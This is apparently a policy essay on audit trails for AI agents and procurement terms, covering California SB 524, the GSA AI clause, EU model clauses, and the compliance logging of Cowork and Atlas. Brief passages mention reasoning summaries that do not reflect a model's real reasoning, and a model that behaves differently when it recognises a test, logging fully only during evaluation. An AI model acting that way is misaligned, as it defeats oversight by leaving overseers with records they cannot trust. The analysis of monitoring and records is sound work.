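According to LegiPlex, a service that tracks legislation, one earlier version of the bill would have made agencies keep every draft before the final report and required the program itself to maintain the audit trail. The final law requires agencies to keep only the first draft and to maintain the audit trail themselves. It also provides that a draft is not an officer's statement, which makes it harder for a lawyer to present the software's mistake as the officer's earlier account. In July the state's police chiefs' association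 and a large officers' organisation opposed the bill. By September, the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 524* (2025) listed only two sheriff's offices against it, so the amendments may have won over or at least quieted some opponents.

The state estimated that about 600 agencies might together spend somewhat more than $150,000, or around $250 each, on new policies and on making sure their tools complied.

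On 11 December, Axon released a feature for US police that retains drafts, two months after the governor signed the bill and three weeks before the law took effect. Axon (2025) told customers in its release notes that the feature "supports new legislation". As with drug makers and Part 11, the law put the record-keeping duty on the customer, and the vendor changed its product to keep selling to that customer.

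### What the new record still leaves out

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026), dated 18 May, explains what a department can now keep.

| Record | Before December 2025 | Since then | Does SB 524 require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who requested a draft, and from which recordings | Kept | Kept | Yes |
| The software's original draft | Discarded | Kept if the department turns retention on | Yes |
| What the officer told the software before it wrote the draft | Discarded | Discarded, though the log shows that the officer added something | No |
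| Successive edits to the draft | Discarded | Discarded | No |

A defence lawyer who has the original draft can now see that it didn't mention the threatening gesture and that the officer must have added it later. If the draft mentions the gesture and the log shows that the officer added details before it was generated, the lawyer still can't tell whether the model guessed the gesture or the officer supplied it. Officers can now type such details as well as speak them, and a department can let them generate a report from these notes alone, without a recording. The saved draft would then look like the software's work, although every fact in it came from the officer.

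The guide is also unclear about which version the software saves when an officer regenerates a draft. Before inserting a draft into the report, an officer can ask for a longer or shorter version or add more details. Axon writes that the software saves the "initial version" and that this is the version the officer reviewed before inserting it, but these may be different texts. If the software saves the first version and the officer inserts the third, anyone comparing the saved draft with the final report would wrongly attribute some of the software's changes to the officer.

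Draft retention is off by default so that Axon does not store drafts before a department has updated its policies. A department can also choose to have drafts deleted along with the footage they came from. If it deletes footage after two years and keeps reports for ten, the draft will be missing for eight of the years in which California law requires the department to keep it. Axon warns departments with such schedules not to use that setting. Deletions and changes to the retention settings create log entries, so an auditor could at least establish that a draft had existed.

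Other customers benefited only partly. Axon offers first-draft retention to state and local police throughout the US, but not to federal agencies or customers abroad. Departments outside California can choose to turn it on, but those with the most to lose from keeping a record are the least likely to do so. Utah passed a law in 2025 that requires a disclaimer and an officer's certification that the report is accurate. EFF says California's law "went even further" by requiring departments to keep the first draft.

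Even in California, outsiders have limited access because the state exempts police narratives from public records requests. Lawyers and judges in a particular case are the people most likely to see a first draft. SB 524 does not require anyone to compare first drafts with final reports across a department, which is how someone would find a persistent fault in the software.

### Buying AI without a tender

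A city could have asked for the first draft in its contract without waiting for a law. But many departments acquired Draft One in ways that gave them little occasion to write a specification. EFF found that police often received it through a trial or pilot, or added it to an existing arrangement with Axon, as the sheriff's office in Monroe County, New York, did. EFF's template for records requests therefore covers informal agreements and free trials as well as contracts.

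Nari Johnson and co-authors interviewed city employees about buying AI and found that free trials, small purchases and existing contracts can all bring in tools without the usual review. A free trial involves no spending, so the purchasing office may never hear of it. A small purchase can fall below the amount at which a city has to invite competing bids. An addition to an existing contract looks like more of what the city has already approved, even when it adds a program that writes evidence to a contract for cameras. Interviews can show that these routes exist, but they are a poor way to measure how much of a city's AI arrives through them.

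By the time a trial ends, officers may depend on the tool, and the city has lost some of its leverage. Staff can also become close to the vendor. One Frederick sergeant told Axon in an email that he was "doing sales" because he was demonstrating Draft One to other departments. A city could avoid much of this by reviewing any new AI function before staff use it on real cases, regardless of the function's price or which contract covers it.

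Small cities rarely have the staff to write their own AI requirements. The GovAI Coalition, a group of public agencies that began in San José, California, offers them shared templates, including standard contract terms and a fact sheet on which a vendor describes its AI system. National governments have drafted clauses for the same purpose. If many agencies ask for the same information, a vendor can prepare one answer for all of them, an advantage SAFECode also saw in the federal attestation form.

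The fact sheet has the same weakness as that form, because the vendor is describing its own product. It would have helped with Draft One only if a department had asked what the software discarded and had objected to the answer. Coalition membership does not measure uptake either, because an agency can join without putting the templates into any contract. The number of signed contracts that contain the terms would be better evidence.

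### What auditors could not obtain in Barcelona

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit of the public employment agency Barcelona Activa, shows what happens when a city's contract and its own procedures both leave records out. The agency matches job seekers with employers on behalf of the city council. Its analysts search for candidates on TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform, and send employers a shortlist. The data covered about 497,000 pairings of a candidate with a vacancy between 2017 and 2022.

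Overall, the agency's outcomes for men and women showed no statistically significant difference. In mid-salary jobs, however, women were shortlisted at 79 percent of the men's rate, just below the 80 percent threshold that US practitioners use as a warning sign. People aged 55 and over were absent, although they made up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force.

Galdón-Clavell could measure such gaps but often could not trace them to a cause. TalentClue treated its matching and ranking methods, factor weights, and any internal fairness test results as proprietary. It did not share them with the auditors or Barcelona Activa, so the agency had been using a system it could not examine.

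Nobody recorded which candidates the platform had left out of its search results. Suppose 100 women and 100 men are suitable for a job, the platform returns 40 of the women and 50 of the men, and the analyst shortlists half of each group. The analyst's choices look even-handed, but only a record of the whole pool would show that a suitable woman had a 20 percent chance of being shortlisted, compared with 25 percent for a suitable man.

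The agency's staff also left gaps. Analysts kept no record of the keywords they searched for or why they chose one candidate over another, and the agency did not systematically find out whom employers hired. Galdón-Clavell's company, Eticas, carries out audits of this kind and so has an interest in arguing for more of them, but these gaps are facts the agency could check.

A better contract could have given Barcelona Activa the vendor's fairness tests and a list of the candidates each search excluded. The agency was responsible for recording the analysts' keywords and reasons, and no clause binding TalentClue would have made agency staff write them down.

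## Government contract terms for AI in the United States and Europe

A single city or police department can rarely get an AI vendor to change its product. The US General Services Administration (GSA) has more bargaining power because it negotiates contracts that agencies across the federal government order from. In 2026 it wrote a clause for those contracts, GSAR 552.239-7001, which requires an audit trail from vendors of AI agents. The requirement stayed in through two rounds of industry comments, but the final version appears to cover only what a vendor's system already records.

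### The memoranda behind the clause

In April 2025, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies in memorandum M-25-22 to protect government data, avoid becoming dependent on one vendor and favour American products when buying AI. In December 2025, OMB issued M-26-04 to carry out an executive order under which agencies should buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. In that memorandum, OMB told agencies to obtain basic documentation from vendors, such as a description of the model and its acceptable-use policy.

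Neither memorandum was mainly about recording what an agent does. Six weeks after the second one, OMB made software vendors' security attestations optional in M-26-05, while GSA was drafting new duties for AI vendors.

GSA released the first draft of *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* on 6 March 2026. The draft took its definition of American AI from M-25-22, included "unbiased AI principles" in line with the executive order, and contained a duty aimed at agents.

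### An audit trail in the March draft

The duty applied to any system that used "reasoning, retrieval, or agentic processes". Such a system had to summarise the steps it took between receiving data and producing a result. It had to make the summary available in its output, in an audit trail and, where applicable, on the user's screen. At a minimum, the government would get:

- a summary of the system's intermediate actions and decision points
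- the system's choices about which model should handle a request, with the reasons
- the method the system used to retrieve information, with links to its sources and the relevant excerpts

An agency could use this to catch errors in an agent's research. For example, an agent might tell a benefits officer that an applicant earns too much to qualify. The officer could see that the agent had searched the web and relied on a page giving last year's income limit, and could correct the answer before the applicant lost a payment.

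The list is less useful for an agent that takes actions. Suppose the agent reads twelve files, writes a summary and emails it to two outside addresses. A vendor could summarize the intermediate actions as "Read files, drafted summary, shared result", and nothing in GSA's draft clearly required more. An auditor checking those emails would need the recipients, the attachment's hash and the grant under which a person approved them. GSA seems to have been thinking mainly of systems that answer questions, since the draft required a summary "from data input to data output".

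Other parts of the draft partly made up for this. The government would own all data outputs, which GSA defined to include logs and "any other output or action produced by the AI System". The contractor would have to supply tools to keep detailed records of how the system processed government data and to export that data in open formats. It would also have to log each time one of its people looked at government data, and let the government see the log. The Cyber Safety Review Board had recommended something similar for cloud companies after the Microsoft intrusion.

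When an agency placed an order, it and the contractor could agree to change several paragraphs, including those on data rights and model changes. They could not change the paragraph that contained the agent duty, so an agency could not have given up the audit trail in exchange for a lower price.

The rules on keeping logs were weaker. The contractor had to preserve relevant logs for 90 days "from a security incident", not from its discovery. If an agent leaked files in January and the agency found out in May, the 90 days would have run out. When the contract ended, the contractor had to delete all government data, including logs, unless the government told it otherwise, so an agency could lose any audit trail it had not exported by then.

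The penalties also show that GSA put its unbiased AI principles ahead of audit trails. If the agency ended a contract because the contractor violated those principles, the contractor would owe the cost of removing its system. The draft set no comparable charge for a missing audit trail, so the agency would have only suspension and the ordinary remedies for breach of contract.

### Objections from contractors

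Most early criticism concerned the draft's breadth. It covered AI that contractors used in their own work as well as AI they sold, and in April the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement warned that it could extend to incidental use of tools embedded in commercial software. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) adds complaints about the ban on foreign components, the government's unlimited licence to use the system, and GSA's decision to proceed without formal rulemaking.

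GSA postponed the clause and published a revised draft on 17 June. The revised clause applied only where a language model processed government data, and it exempted models that were part of a common commercial product or incidental to the purchase. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, expected contractors to test the limits of "incidental". A vendor could plausibly argue that an agent built into a larger records system was only a secondary feature.

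According to Pullin and colleagues, the June text still required that the model be able to summarise its reasoning from input to output and that the contractor make that record auditable, including for agentic processes.

The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), filed on 3 August, raised the main objection to the proposed clause. Most federal contractors use or build on another company's model rather than developing their own, and the Coalition argued that they cannot compel the developer to disclose intermediate steps. Large model providers offer standard terms that customers cannot negotiate.

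The objection is fair for the model's reasoning, which takes place on the developer's servers, but much weaker for the agent's actions. A contractor that builds an agent on someone else's model usually runs the harness around it, which can record each request to send an email or change a file without the developer's help. GSA could have answered the objection with a strict requirement to log actions and a looser one to summarise reasoning.

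The Coalition also wanted GSA to drop an audit logging requirement for cases where contractors' staff used commercial AI tools as general aids. It read the June text as requiring every employee to log every use, which it called "operationally unworkable". A log is useful because software writes it automatically, though having employees write the entries by hand would indeed be a bad system.

The same requirement also meant that the contractor's audit logs had to track processing "without capturing or displaying actual Government Data". The June draft counted prompts, documents and even user account information as government data. Read literally, the draft barred the log from recording who had asked the agent to do something or what the agent had sent. GSA was reasonably trying to stop contractors' staff from reading government files, but a log that only the agency could open would have protected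 the files while still recording those details.

Some critics thought the agent duty required too little. According to Alston & Bird, a law firm that summarised GSA's listening session of 14 July, commenters warned that summaries of intermediate steps might give "a false sense of security" and said they would prefer access to the unsummarised reasoning. They also wanted incident reports to cover behaviour that a model initiates itself.

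Research supports the warning about summaries. Work published by Anthropic found that the steps a reasoning model writes out before answering need not reflect how it reached its answer. Unsummarised reasoning is also hard to buy. *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a LessWrong post about testing such reasoning, notes that newer Claude models and all the GPT and Gemini models it covers expose only a summary. A contractor that builds on one of these models would pass on a summary of an account that may itself be incomplete. Neither problem affects a harness's record of when an agent sent an email and to which address.

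The largest companies worried more about other terms than about the audit trail. Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI and to the unbiased AI principles, among other things. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents contractors, asked for a phased timeline and for relief from duties that developers of freely downloadable models could not carry out.

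### The final text

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September in memorandum RGO-2026-01 as a class deviation, a change to its own purchasing rules that takes effect before any formal rulemaking. The clause took effect on 19 October. According to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), GSA planned to add it on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. Contracting officers decide whether to add it to other existing contracts.

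| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Contracts for AI, including AI the contractor uses to do the work | A language model processes government data, with two exceptions | The government buys a product with a language model as a material feature, including agentic systems |
| Record of an agent's steps | Summary required, in an audit trail | Kept | Kept, to the extent that the system performs and records them |
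| Notice within 72 hours | Security incidents | Security incidents and any known breach of the clause | Material violations of the clause |
| Other companies in the supply chain | The contractor is responsible for them | They accept the terms or attest to compliance | Terms passed down, attestations and documented checks |
| Government testing | At any time, with its own benchmarks | Kept | Kept |

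The best account of what happened to the agent duty is a blog post, *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), which recommends parts of the clause to private buyers. According to the post, the contractor must provide a summary of recorded intermediate actions, model routing decisions, retrieval sources and access by human reviewers. The government must be able to get this summary through a documented software interface that includes an administrative audit trail. These requirements apply only "to the extent the system performs and records those functions".

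A vendor that records less would therefore have to provide less. If GSA had bought Axon's report-writing software under this wording in early 2025, Axon could have correctly replied that its system did not record the first draft of a report. The March draft of the clause specified what the vendor had to summarise, whereas under the final clause this seems to depend on how the vendor's system is already designed.

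A second provision may reduce this problem. If a required capability does not exist when the government awards the contract, the contractor can use its best efforts to develop it and supply something else in the meantime. That allowance makes sense only if the clause requires some capabilities that a system may not yet have, which is hard to reconcile with a duty limited to what the system records. Zava mostly paraphrases the paragraph, so it is unclear which reading the memorandum's own wording supports, and contracting officers may also disagree about it.

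The final clause also cautions that the summary is "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". This improves on the March draft, which called for decision points and a "rationale" as though the system could report them reliably.

GSA's final clause explicitly covers agentic systems, chatbots and AI-enabled document tools, so a vendor can no longer avoid it by calling an office agent part of a word processor. But the clause does not normally apply to AI that a contractor uses only internally. If a consulting firm uses agents to write a report for an agency, the agency gets the report but no right to the agents' records.

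Contractors must use their best efforts to check the subcontractors that handle government data, and can show compliance partly through attestations from those subcontractors. This requirement applies more widely than the abandoned software form, which the developer of an underlying model would not have had to sign. The Coalition had said that large providers do not sign attestations for individual customers, and asked GSA to accept the providers' existing security certificates instead. If the Coalition is right about the providers, many contractors will have to rely on records of their own efforts to check them.

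In June the clause required the contractor to report "any known non-adherence" within 72 hours. The Coalition complained that this would produce a flood of notices about trivial lapses, and GSA limited the duty to material violations. The narrower duty is more workable, but the contractor now makes the first judgement about what is material. If an agent stops logging for a weekend, the contractor could honestly decide that the gap is not worth reporting, since the agent may have done nothing wrong in that time. Listing a loss of logs as a reportable event would have removed the need for that judgement.

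*GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), FedScoop's first report on the final text, adds that the government can now suspend a system at any time, without waiting for a performance problem. The final text mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and requires contractors to make only reasonable efforts to have their models answer factually. Industry won more on that subject than on any other. A later article, *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026), reports that some earlier commenters were relieved but still worried about how the clause would work in practice.

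### What an auditor would still be missing

The clause helps agencies most by making records easier to obtain. The drafts gave the government ownership of logs that reveal how it uses a system, and gave the contractor purely technical data such as processing times. Commenters at the listening session wanted all logs and metadata excluded. GSA's final text excludes "technical system-level generated information" but defines "government usage context" to cover records that exist because the government used the model and that reveal how it works. A log of an agent's emails would probably count as usage context. Together with the software interface, this leaves a federal agency much better placed to obtain records than the Commerce Department was in 2023, when it had to ask Microsoft for logs of its own mailboxes.

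The clause helps far less in checking whether the summary is complete. The contractor's system writes the summary, and no published account of the final text mentions an independent record that would expose an omission. An agency can create one by routing the agent's email through its own gateway, but it has to do so on its own initiative.

The terms are also weak on approvals. The March draft required a means for people to oversee the system and intervene, but did not require the system to record who had approved which action. The final text, as Zava describes it, adds access by human reviewers to the list, which seems to mean that someone looked at the data. An auditor still could not tell whether a person had approved a particular email to a particular address.

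If the system keeps a routing record, it should show which model handled a request. Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to both the old and new models, for 30 days if the new one is a major version and 15 days if it is a minor one. If a change weakens performance or safeguards, the contractor must report it within seven days of noticing it.

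These periods are shorter when another company controls the model. The contractor must pass on the developer's notice within five business days and use its best efforts to arrange access to the successor. In an example from Zava, Anthropic announced on 30 September 2026 that it would retire a Claude model on 30 November. A contractor that used all five business days would have told the agency on 7 October, leaving it 54 days to test the replacement. If a developer gave only two weeks' notice, the agency might have one week. Notices also do not show which version produced a particular log entry. A vendor may move its users to a new model gradually, so two requests made on the same afternoon may go to different versions.

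The clause binds contractors but does not require anyone to read the records, so an agency can have a full right to an audit trail and never look at it.

The right to test may be the most valuable part. The government can run automated assessments of the system as its employees use it, for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government". That wording is broad enough to let an agency run an acceptance test on the audit trail and repeat it whenever it likes.

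Under the June draft, the government could also keep its benchmarks secret unless it used the results as grounds for action over bias. Industry wanted published, objective measures, which would have been fairer to contractors but would have let them prepare for the test. eClinicalWorks allegedly passed its certification by preparing for sixteen drugs it knew the tester would prescribe. Secrecy is less effective against the model itself, because a model may recognise a test and behave differently than in normal use, as commenters told GSA. An agent might log every email during an evaluation and miss some afterwards, so an agency would do better to hide a few test tasks among ordinary work.

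The clause had been in force for less than seven weeks by early December 2026, so it is too soon to know whether vendors have built anything because of it. An agency that wants to find out could retrieve one of the summaries during a pilot and look for what is missing, as Zava recommends to private buyers.

### What the government bargained for

Many agencies had acquired their AI before the clause existed. In 2025 GSA began OneGov, a programme that negotiates with technology companies for the whole government. That August it announced a series of deals and presented their low prices as the achievement. OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products for $1 per agency for a year, and Google charged 47 cents.

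A price of $1 gives the vendor a foothold in a very large market and lets agencies try the product with almost no risk to their budgets. It also weakens the buyer. The cities that took AI tools on free trials had little reason to write a specification, and a federal agency paying $1 is in much the same position. It cannot withhold a meaningful payment if the logs are useless. Its remaining leverage is that the vendor hopes to charge full price later.

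The final GSA clause works poorly at such prices. If the government terminates for cause, the clause limits what the contractor owes for removing its system to 25 percent of the value of the affected order. That limit would be $100,000 on a $400,000 order, but only 25 cents on a $1 order. GSA could avoid this by setting a minimum amount for the limit or by basing it on the commercial price of the service.

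Discounts are still central to the programme. *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business* (Konkel, 2026) describes an October deal that offers government customers "significant discounts" on licences and pilots until September 2028.

The government has bargained much harder over what it may do with AI. Early in 2026 the Defense Department demanded that Anthropic let it use the company's model for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When the company refused the demand, all federal agencies were told to stop using its technology, according to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*. GSA's March draft, released days later, would have given the government a licence for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited systems from refusing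 requests because of the vendor's own policies. GSA dropped both provisions in June.

The dispute is relevant to audit trails because it shows that the federal government can walk away from a leading AI company over a contract term. It is hard to argue that the government had no practical alternative, as one could about Microsoft's email service in 2023. The government used this bargaining power to obtain freedom of use, but for agent records it accepted the qualifier "to the extent the system performs and records".

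If a vendor gives up control over how a customer uses its model, records of that use become the main way for anyone to find out what the customer did, and the customer holds those records. An inspector general or a court could ask an agency for an agent's audit trail, but the GSA clause gives the contracting agency access and creates no new right for anyone else.

### Europe's model clauses and the AI Act

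European public buyers have had standard AI terms for longer, though they don't have to use them. A group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission published model contractual clauses in 2023, building on terms the city of Amsterdam had written for algorithms. The group updated the clauses in March 2025 to match the EU's AI Act. They come in a full version for systems the Act classes as high-risk and a lighter version for others.

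The full version requires the supplier to design the system to record events automatically while it operates, and to make its functioning traceable to a degree that suits its purpose. It also gives the buyer a right to audit whether the supplier is meeting the clauses. Because the clauses cover only matters specific to AI, buyers attach them to an ordinary contract, which must cover payment, liability and acceptance. A buyer that adopts the logging term without adding an acceptance test to the main contract has not arranged a way to check the log.

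The logging term follows Article 12 of the AI Act. Under Article 12, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events throughout its lifetime. The events are those relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk, or in which someone has substantially changed it
- helping the provider monitor the product after selling it
- helping the organisation that uses the system monitor its operation

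Other articles require the provider and the user to keep the logs they control for at least six months. This is an advantage over GSA's March draft, which set no general retention period and required contractors to preserve logs only after a security incident.

Article 12 of the Act requires software that identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features to record when each use started and ended, which database it searched, the input that produced a match, and who verified the result. A tester can check for each of these. Providers of all other high-risk systems choose which events to log, subject to the three purposes and to technical standards, so two providers could build very different logs.

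It also leaves out many agents. The AI Act classes a system as high-risk mainly by its use, such as recruitment, credit or policing. An office agent that summarises documents and emails them would usually not count as high-risk. The recruitment platform in Barcelona probably would, because it filtered and ranked job candidates. Even then, Article 12 would not clearly have required a list of the people each search left out, which the auditors needed. The city would have had to write that requirement into its contract.

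The EU has postponed the compliance date for high-risk uses such as recruitment from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, it has moved the date from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies and standards bodies had argued that the technical standards would not be ready. A public buyer can use the model clauses to get an equivalent log during the delay. This is a good time to ask, because the supplier would legally have to build most of it before the end of 2027 anyway.

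It is unclear how many buyers have asked for the clauses, because there seems to be no public count of contracts that contain them, and a city can endorse them without ever using them. Suppliers can also easily negotiate the clauses away, because no buyer is bound to insist on them. GSA's clause has weaker wording on logs, but contracting officers must include it wherever it applies.

### Should contracts make AI policy?

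The case for governing AI through purchasing predates AI agents. In 2019, the legal scholars Deirdre Mulligan and Kenneth Bamberger argued that government agencies buy machine-learning systems as if they were office equipment, even though designing these systems involves policy choices. For example, a system that scores people for risk needs a threshold, which determines how many harmless people the agency will inconvenience to catch one dangerous person. If the agency does not set the threshold during the purchase, the vendor sets it during design, without the public or the agency's own experts taking part. Mulligan and Bamberger wanted agencies to deliberate over such choices openly and to buy systems whose workings officials can question.

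Cary Coglianese, a scholar of regulation, and several co-authors make the related argument that an agency has more power over a vendor before signing a contract than after. When a person challenges a government decision made with an algorithm, the agency may have to explain the decision, and the vendor may refuse to help by claiming a trade secret. The agency can do little about this by then, but before signing it can make disclosure a condition of the sale. Contracts can also set standards for AI while legislators are still debating them. The Barcelona case supports the argument about timing, because the employment agency had no right to see how its own platform ranked people.

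GSA made its requests before signing contracts, but still added exceptions in response to vendors' objections. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports in *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) that the June draft added a trade secret exception to the documentation duties. An agency might therefore still face the refusal that Coglianese's approach was supposed to prevent.

Industry critics at the listening session objected to GSA's method as well as its terms. They argued that GSA was overriding standard commercial licences, that the clause might conflict with a law favouring ordinary commercial products, and that it went against a wider effort to remove purchasing rules that no statute requires. These arguments would apply to almost any special requirement, including a useful one. If federal agencies could buy only what vendors already sold to everyone, they could not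 have asked for the C2 audit functions in the 1980s.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches government procurement law at George Washington University, has criticised the use of contracts to settle how the government may use AI. The two parties to a contract often negotiate it out of public view, and they can change it later. Legislation involves people outside the negotiation and continues to bind both parties when their interests change. In the Anthropic dispute, limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons depended on whether one company would hold out against its customer.

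Her criticism is strongest for questions such as whether an agency should use AI to watch citizens, because the answer affects people who have no part in the contract and should not depend on a vendor's need for revenue. An audit trail is better suited to a contract because its details depend on the product and what the agency uses it for, and a legislature would struggle to specify them. But the vendor and agency may both prefer a less detailed record, as Axon and some of its police customers did, and then only a law like California's will require more.

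GSA partly addressed the complaint about secrecy by publishing two drafts and taking comments on both. It received more than 75 comments over the summer. But Alston & Bird describes the groups invited to speak in July as industry associations, companies, academics and individual practitioners. That list does not include people whose benefits or applications an AI agent might handle, who would have had the most reason to ask for a record of what the agent did.

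The clause is also easy to undo. It remains GSA policy until the agency rescinds it or completes a formal rulemaking, for which no dates are known. OMB withdrew the software attestation requirement with a memorandum, and GSA could withdraw the audit trail requirement in much the same way. A formal rule would take longer to adopt and repeal, so vendors would have more reason to build for it.

Tillipman took part in the July session anyway. She proposed a test for deciding which records reveal how the government works, and GSA's final definition of "government usage context" resembles it. The definition should help an agency claim its AI agents' logs as government data, if the vendor's system recorded them.

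## What business customers obtained from AI agent vendors

GSA's clause entitles federal agencies only to the agent records that the vendor's system creates. Agencies therefore depend on what vendors build into their standard products, and so do private companies, which mostly buy agents on the vendor's terms. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI offered businesses an agent whose activity did not appear in the compliance records those businesses already used. Anthropic added most of the missing activity in August, while activity from OpenAI's Atlas browser was still missing as of July.

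### Claude Cowork before August 2026

Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, reads and edits files and can connect to services such as email. According to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), a preview for individual subscribers began on 12 January, the general release was on 9 April, and versions for the web and phones started to roll out on 7 July.

By March, companies could use the Cowork preview too. Anthropic warned them in *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) that its audit logs, data exports and Compliance API did not cover Cowork. A company's compliance staff use the Compliance API to download records of employees' chats with Claude. Cowork kept each session's history on the employee's computer, and administrators could not export it. Anthropic told companies that needed audit trails, "do not enable Cowork for regulated workloads".

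The warning was clear, but Anthropic's Cowork was on by default. Administrators could switch it off for the whole organisation, but they had to contact Anthropic to limit it to certain teams.

Companies could already receive a stream of events through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending such data to a customer's own monitoring system. Anthropic expanded the stream with the general release. According to Anthropic's *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise*, the expanded stream includes tool calls, calls to connectors (links to outside services such as Gmail), files read or modified, and whether each action was approved manually or automatically. But compliance staff still could not download a transcript of an employee's requests and the agent's actions.

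According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the Compliance API began returning transcripts of cloud sessions on 3 August and of sessions on employees' computers on 11 August, and both features left beta on 26 August. The desktop version had therefore been on general release for four months without these transcripts, while the delay for the web version was at most four weeks.

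### Did customers ask for the transcripts?

Some evidence suggests that customers' demands shaped the April release. The New Stack's *Anthropic takes Claude Cowork out of preview and straight into the enterprise* (2026) quotes an Anthropic spokesperson as saying that companies had held back because Cowork lacked "the governance layer CIOs need before greenlighting anything at scale". Anthropic wrote in its announcement that early business users had raised questions about access, spending and how to see what teams were doing. Both statements are marketing, and neither identifies a customer or a contract term.

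The spokesperson also said that the April launch "closes that gap", although Anthropic did not add transcripts until August. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* again described the change as closing a gap and did not mention any customer's request, so it is unknown why Anthropic added transcripts then.

Commercial pressure is a plausible explanation. By its own advice, Anthropic could not sell Cowork for regulated work to anyone who needed an audit trail. Customers also had an alternative from March, when Microsoft launched Copilot Cowork. The New Stack reported that Copilot Cowork used the same Claude engine and harness as Cowork but ran inside the customer's Microsoft cloud, where Microsoft's existing governance features would cover it. A bank's buyer could have pointed this out to Anthropic without writing a specification, but no public document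 shows that one did.

After building the transcripts, Anthropic gave them to every Enterprise plan customer that used its Compliance API, without requiring a separate integration. By November, the API also covered Anthropic's agents in Chrome, Slack, and Microsoft and Google office software.

### What a Cowork transcript contains

If an employee asks Cowork to email a report to a client, the transcript contains the request, the model's replies, the email tool call with inputs such as the recipient, and any text the tool returned. According to Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts*, transcripts of sessions on an employee's computer also record which model produced each reply. For those sessions, this closes one of the measurement gaps described earlier, but the documented format for cloud sessions has no such field.

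Anthropic writes the transcripts of computer-based sessions on its own servers, from the requests that reach its models, so an employee can't remove an entry by editing the history on the computer. But the transcript shows what the employee asked Claude to do and what Claude returned, "not what occurred on the device". If the email tool reports success, the transcript contains that report, but only the mail gateway can confirm that the email left.

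The transcripts of these sessions leave out:

- the model's reasoning
- the system prompt, which contains the agent's standing instructions
- the definitions of the tools and the configuration of the connectors
- images, PDFs and other non-text content, which includes web search results and the output of code the agent ran

The missing search results would matter to the benefits officer whose agent relied on a page with last year's income limit. The transcript would keep the search query and the wrong answer, but not the results or the citations attached to the answer. GSA's March draft would have required an audit trail to include links to the sources.

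Anthropic marks many of the gaps with labels showing that a message was too large, that its retention period had ended, or that someone cancelled the response before it finished. This is much better than leaving the gaps unmarked, because an auditor at least knows what to ask about. But an auditor can't tell from the label "not captured" whether Anthropic has no record of the message or has one and is withholding it under its data-handling policies.

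### Approvals are in a different record

The transcript format has no field for who approved an action, but the event stream records whether the user approved or rejected each tool call, or Cowork ran it automatically. In Cowork's automatic mode, a classifier decides whether some calls may run, and Anthropic says the events include its verdict in recent versions. A firm that claims "a person approves every external email" could use the event stream to look for emails that no person approved.

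By default, however, the events lack the details needed to do this. Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry* explains that an event for a connector call omits the connector's name and the tool's inputs unless the company changes a setting on each employee's device. The setting doesn't affect sessions that start on the web or a phone, or scheduled tasks in the cloud, and their events never include the inputs.

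An employee might use a phone to have Cowork send two emails within a minute. The transcript would show both recipients, and the event stream might show that the user approved one call and the other ran automatically. A shared user identifier links the two records but doesn't show which email the user approved. An auditor would have to work that out from the times, and might not be able to.

Under the default settings, according to Anthropic, employees give approval "per task" for connector tools that can change something. A task can involve several emails, so a single click may also cover more than one.

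The stream is also less independent than the transcript, because the program that sends it normally runs on the employee's device. The program numbers the events, but the numbering restarts when a session resumes, so a missing number is not a reliable sign of a missing event. Anthropic says the stream does not replace audit logging.

### OpenAI's browser and workspace agents

OpenAI introduced compliance exports before it sold agents. *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise*, which OpenAI published in July 2024, presented its first Compliance API as a way for regulated customers to meet logging and audit requirements. That description connects the product to demand from regulated industries more directly than anything Anthropic published about Cowork's transcripts. In December 2025, OpenAI added log files that customers can download but not alter.

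OpenAI's Atlas browser, which includes an agent, launched without Compliance API logs. In July 2026, about nine months after the consumer launch, *ChatGPT Atlas for Enterprise* still listed Atlas as a beta that produced no such logs and could not feed a customer's security monitoring. OpenAI's retention and deletion rules for business data might not cover the agent's activity. The company advised customers to use only low-risk data and to treat Atlas as out of scope if they needed any of the missing controls.

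Atlas was off by default for large customers on the Enterprise plan and on by default for customers on the cheaper Business plan. The companies least likely to have compliance staff therefore got an agent whose activity wasn't logged, without asking for it.

Workspace agents, which carry out tasks for teams in ChatGPT, have better records. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* describes logs of when an agent runs, what triggers it, and how it uses connectors, skills and memory. OpenAI groups these logs into files covering about ten minutes each, and 99 percent of events appear within half an hour. It is supposed to deliver every event at least once, and each event has an identifier so that customers can remove duplicates. Elastic, whose software collects these logs, lists a separate log of prompts, responses and tool calls for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

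These are useful guarantees about delivery and integrity, but not about completeness.

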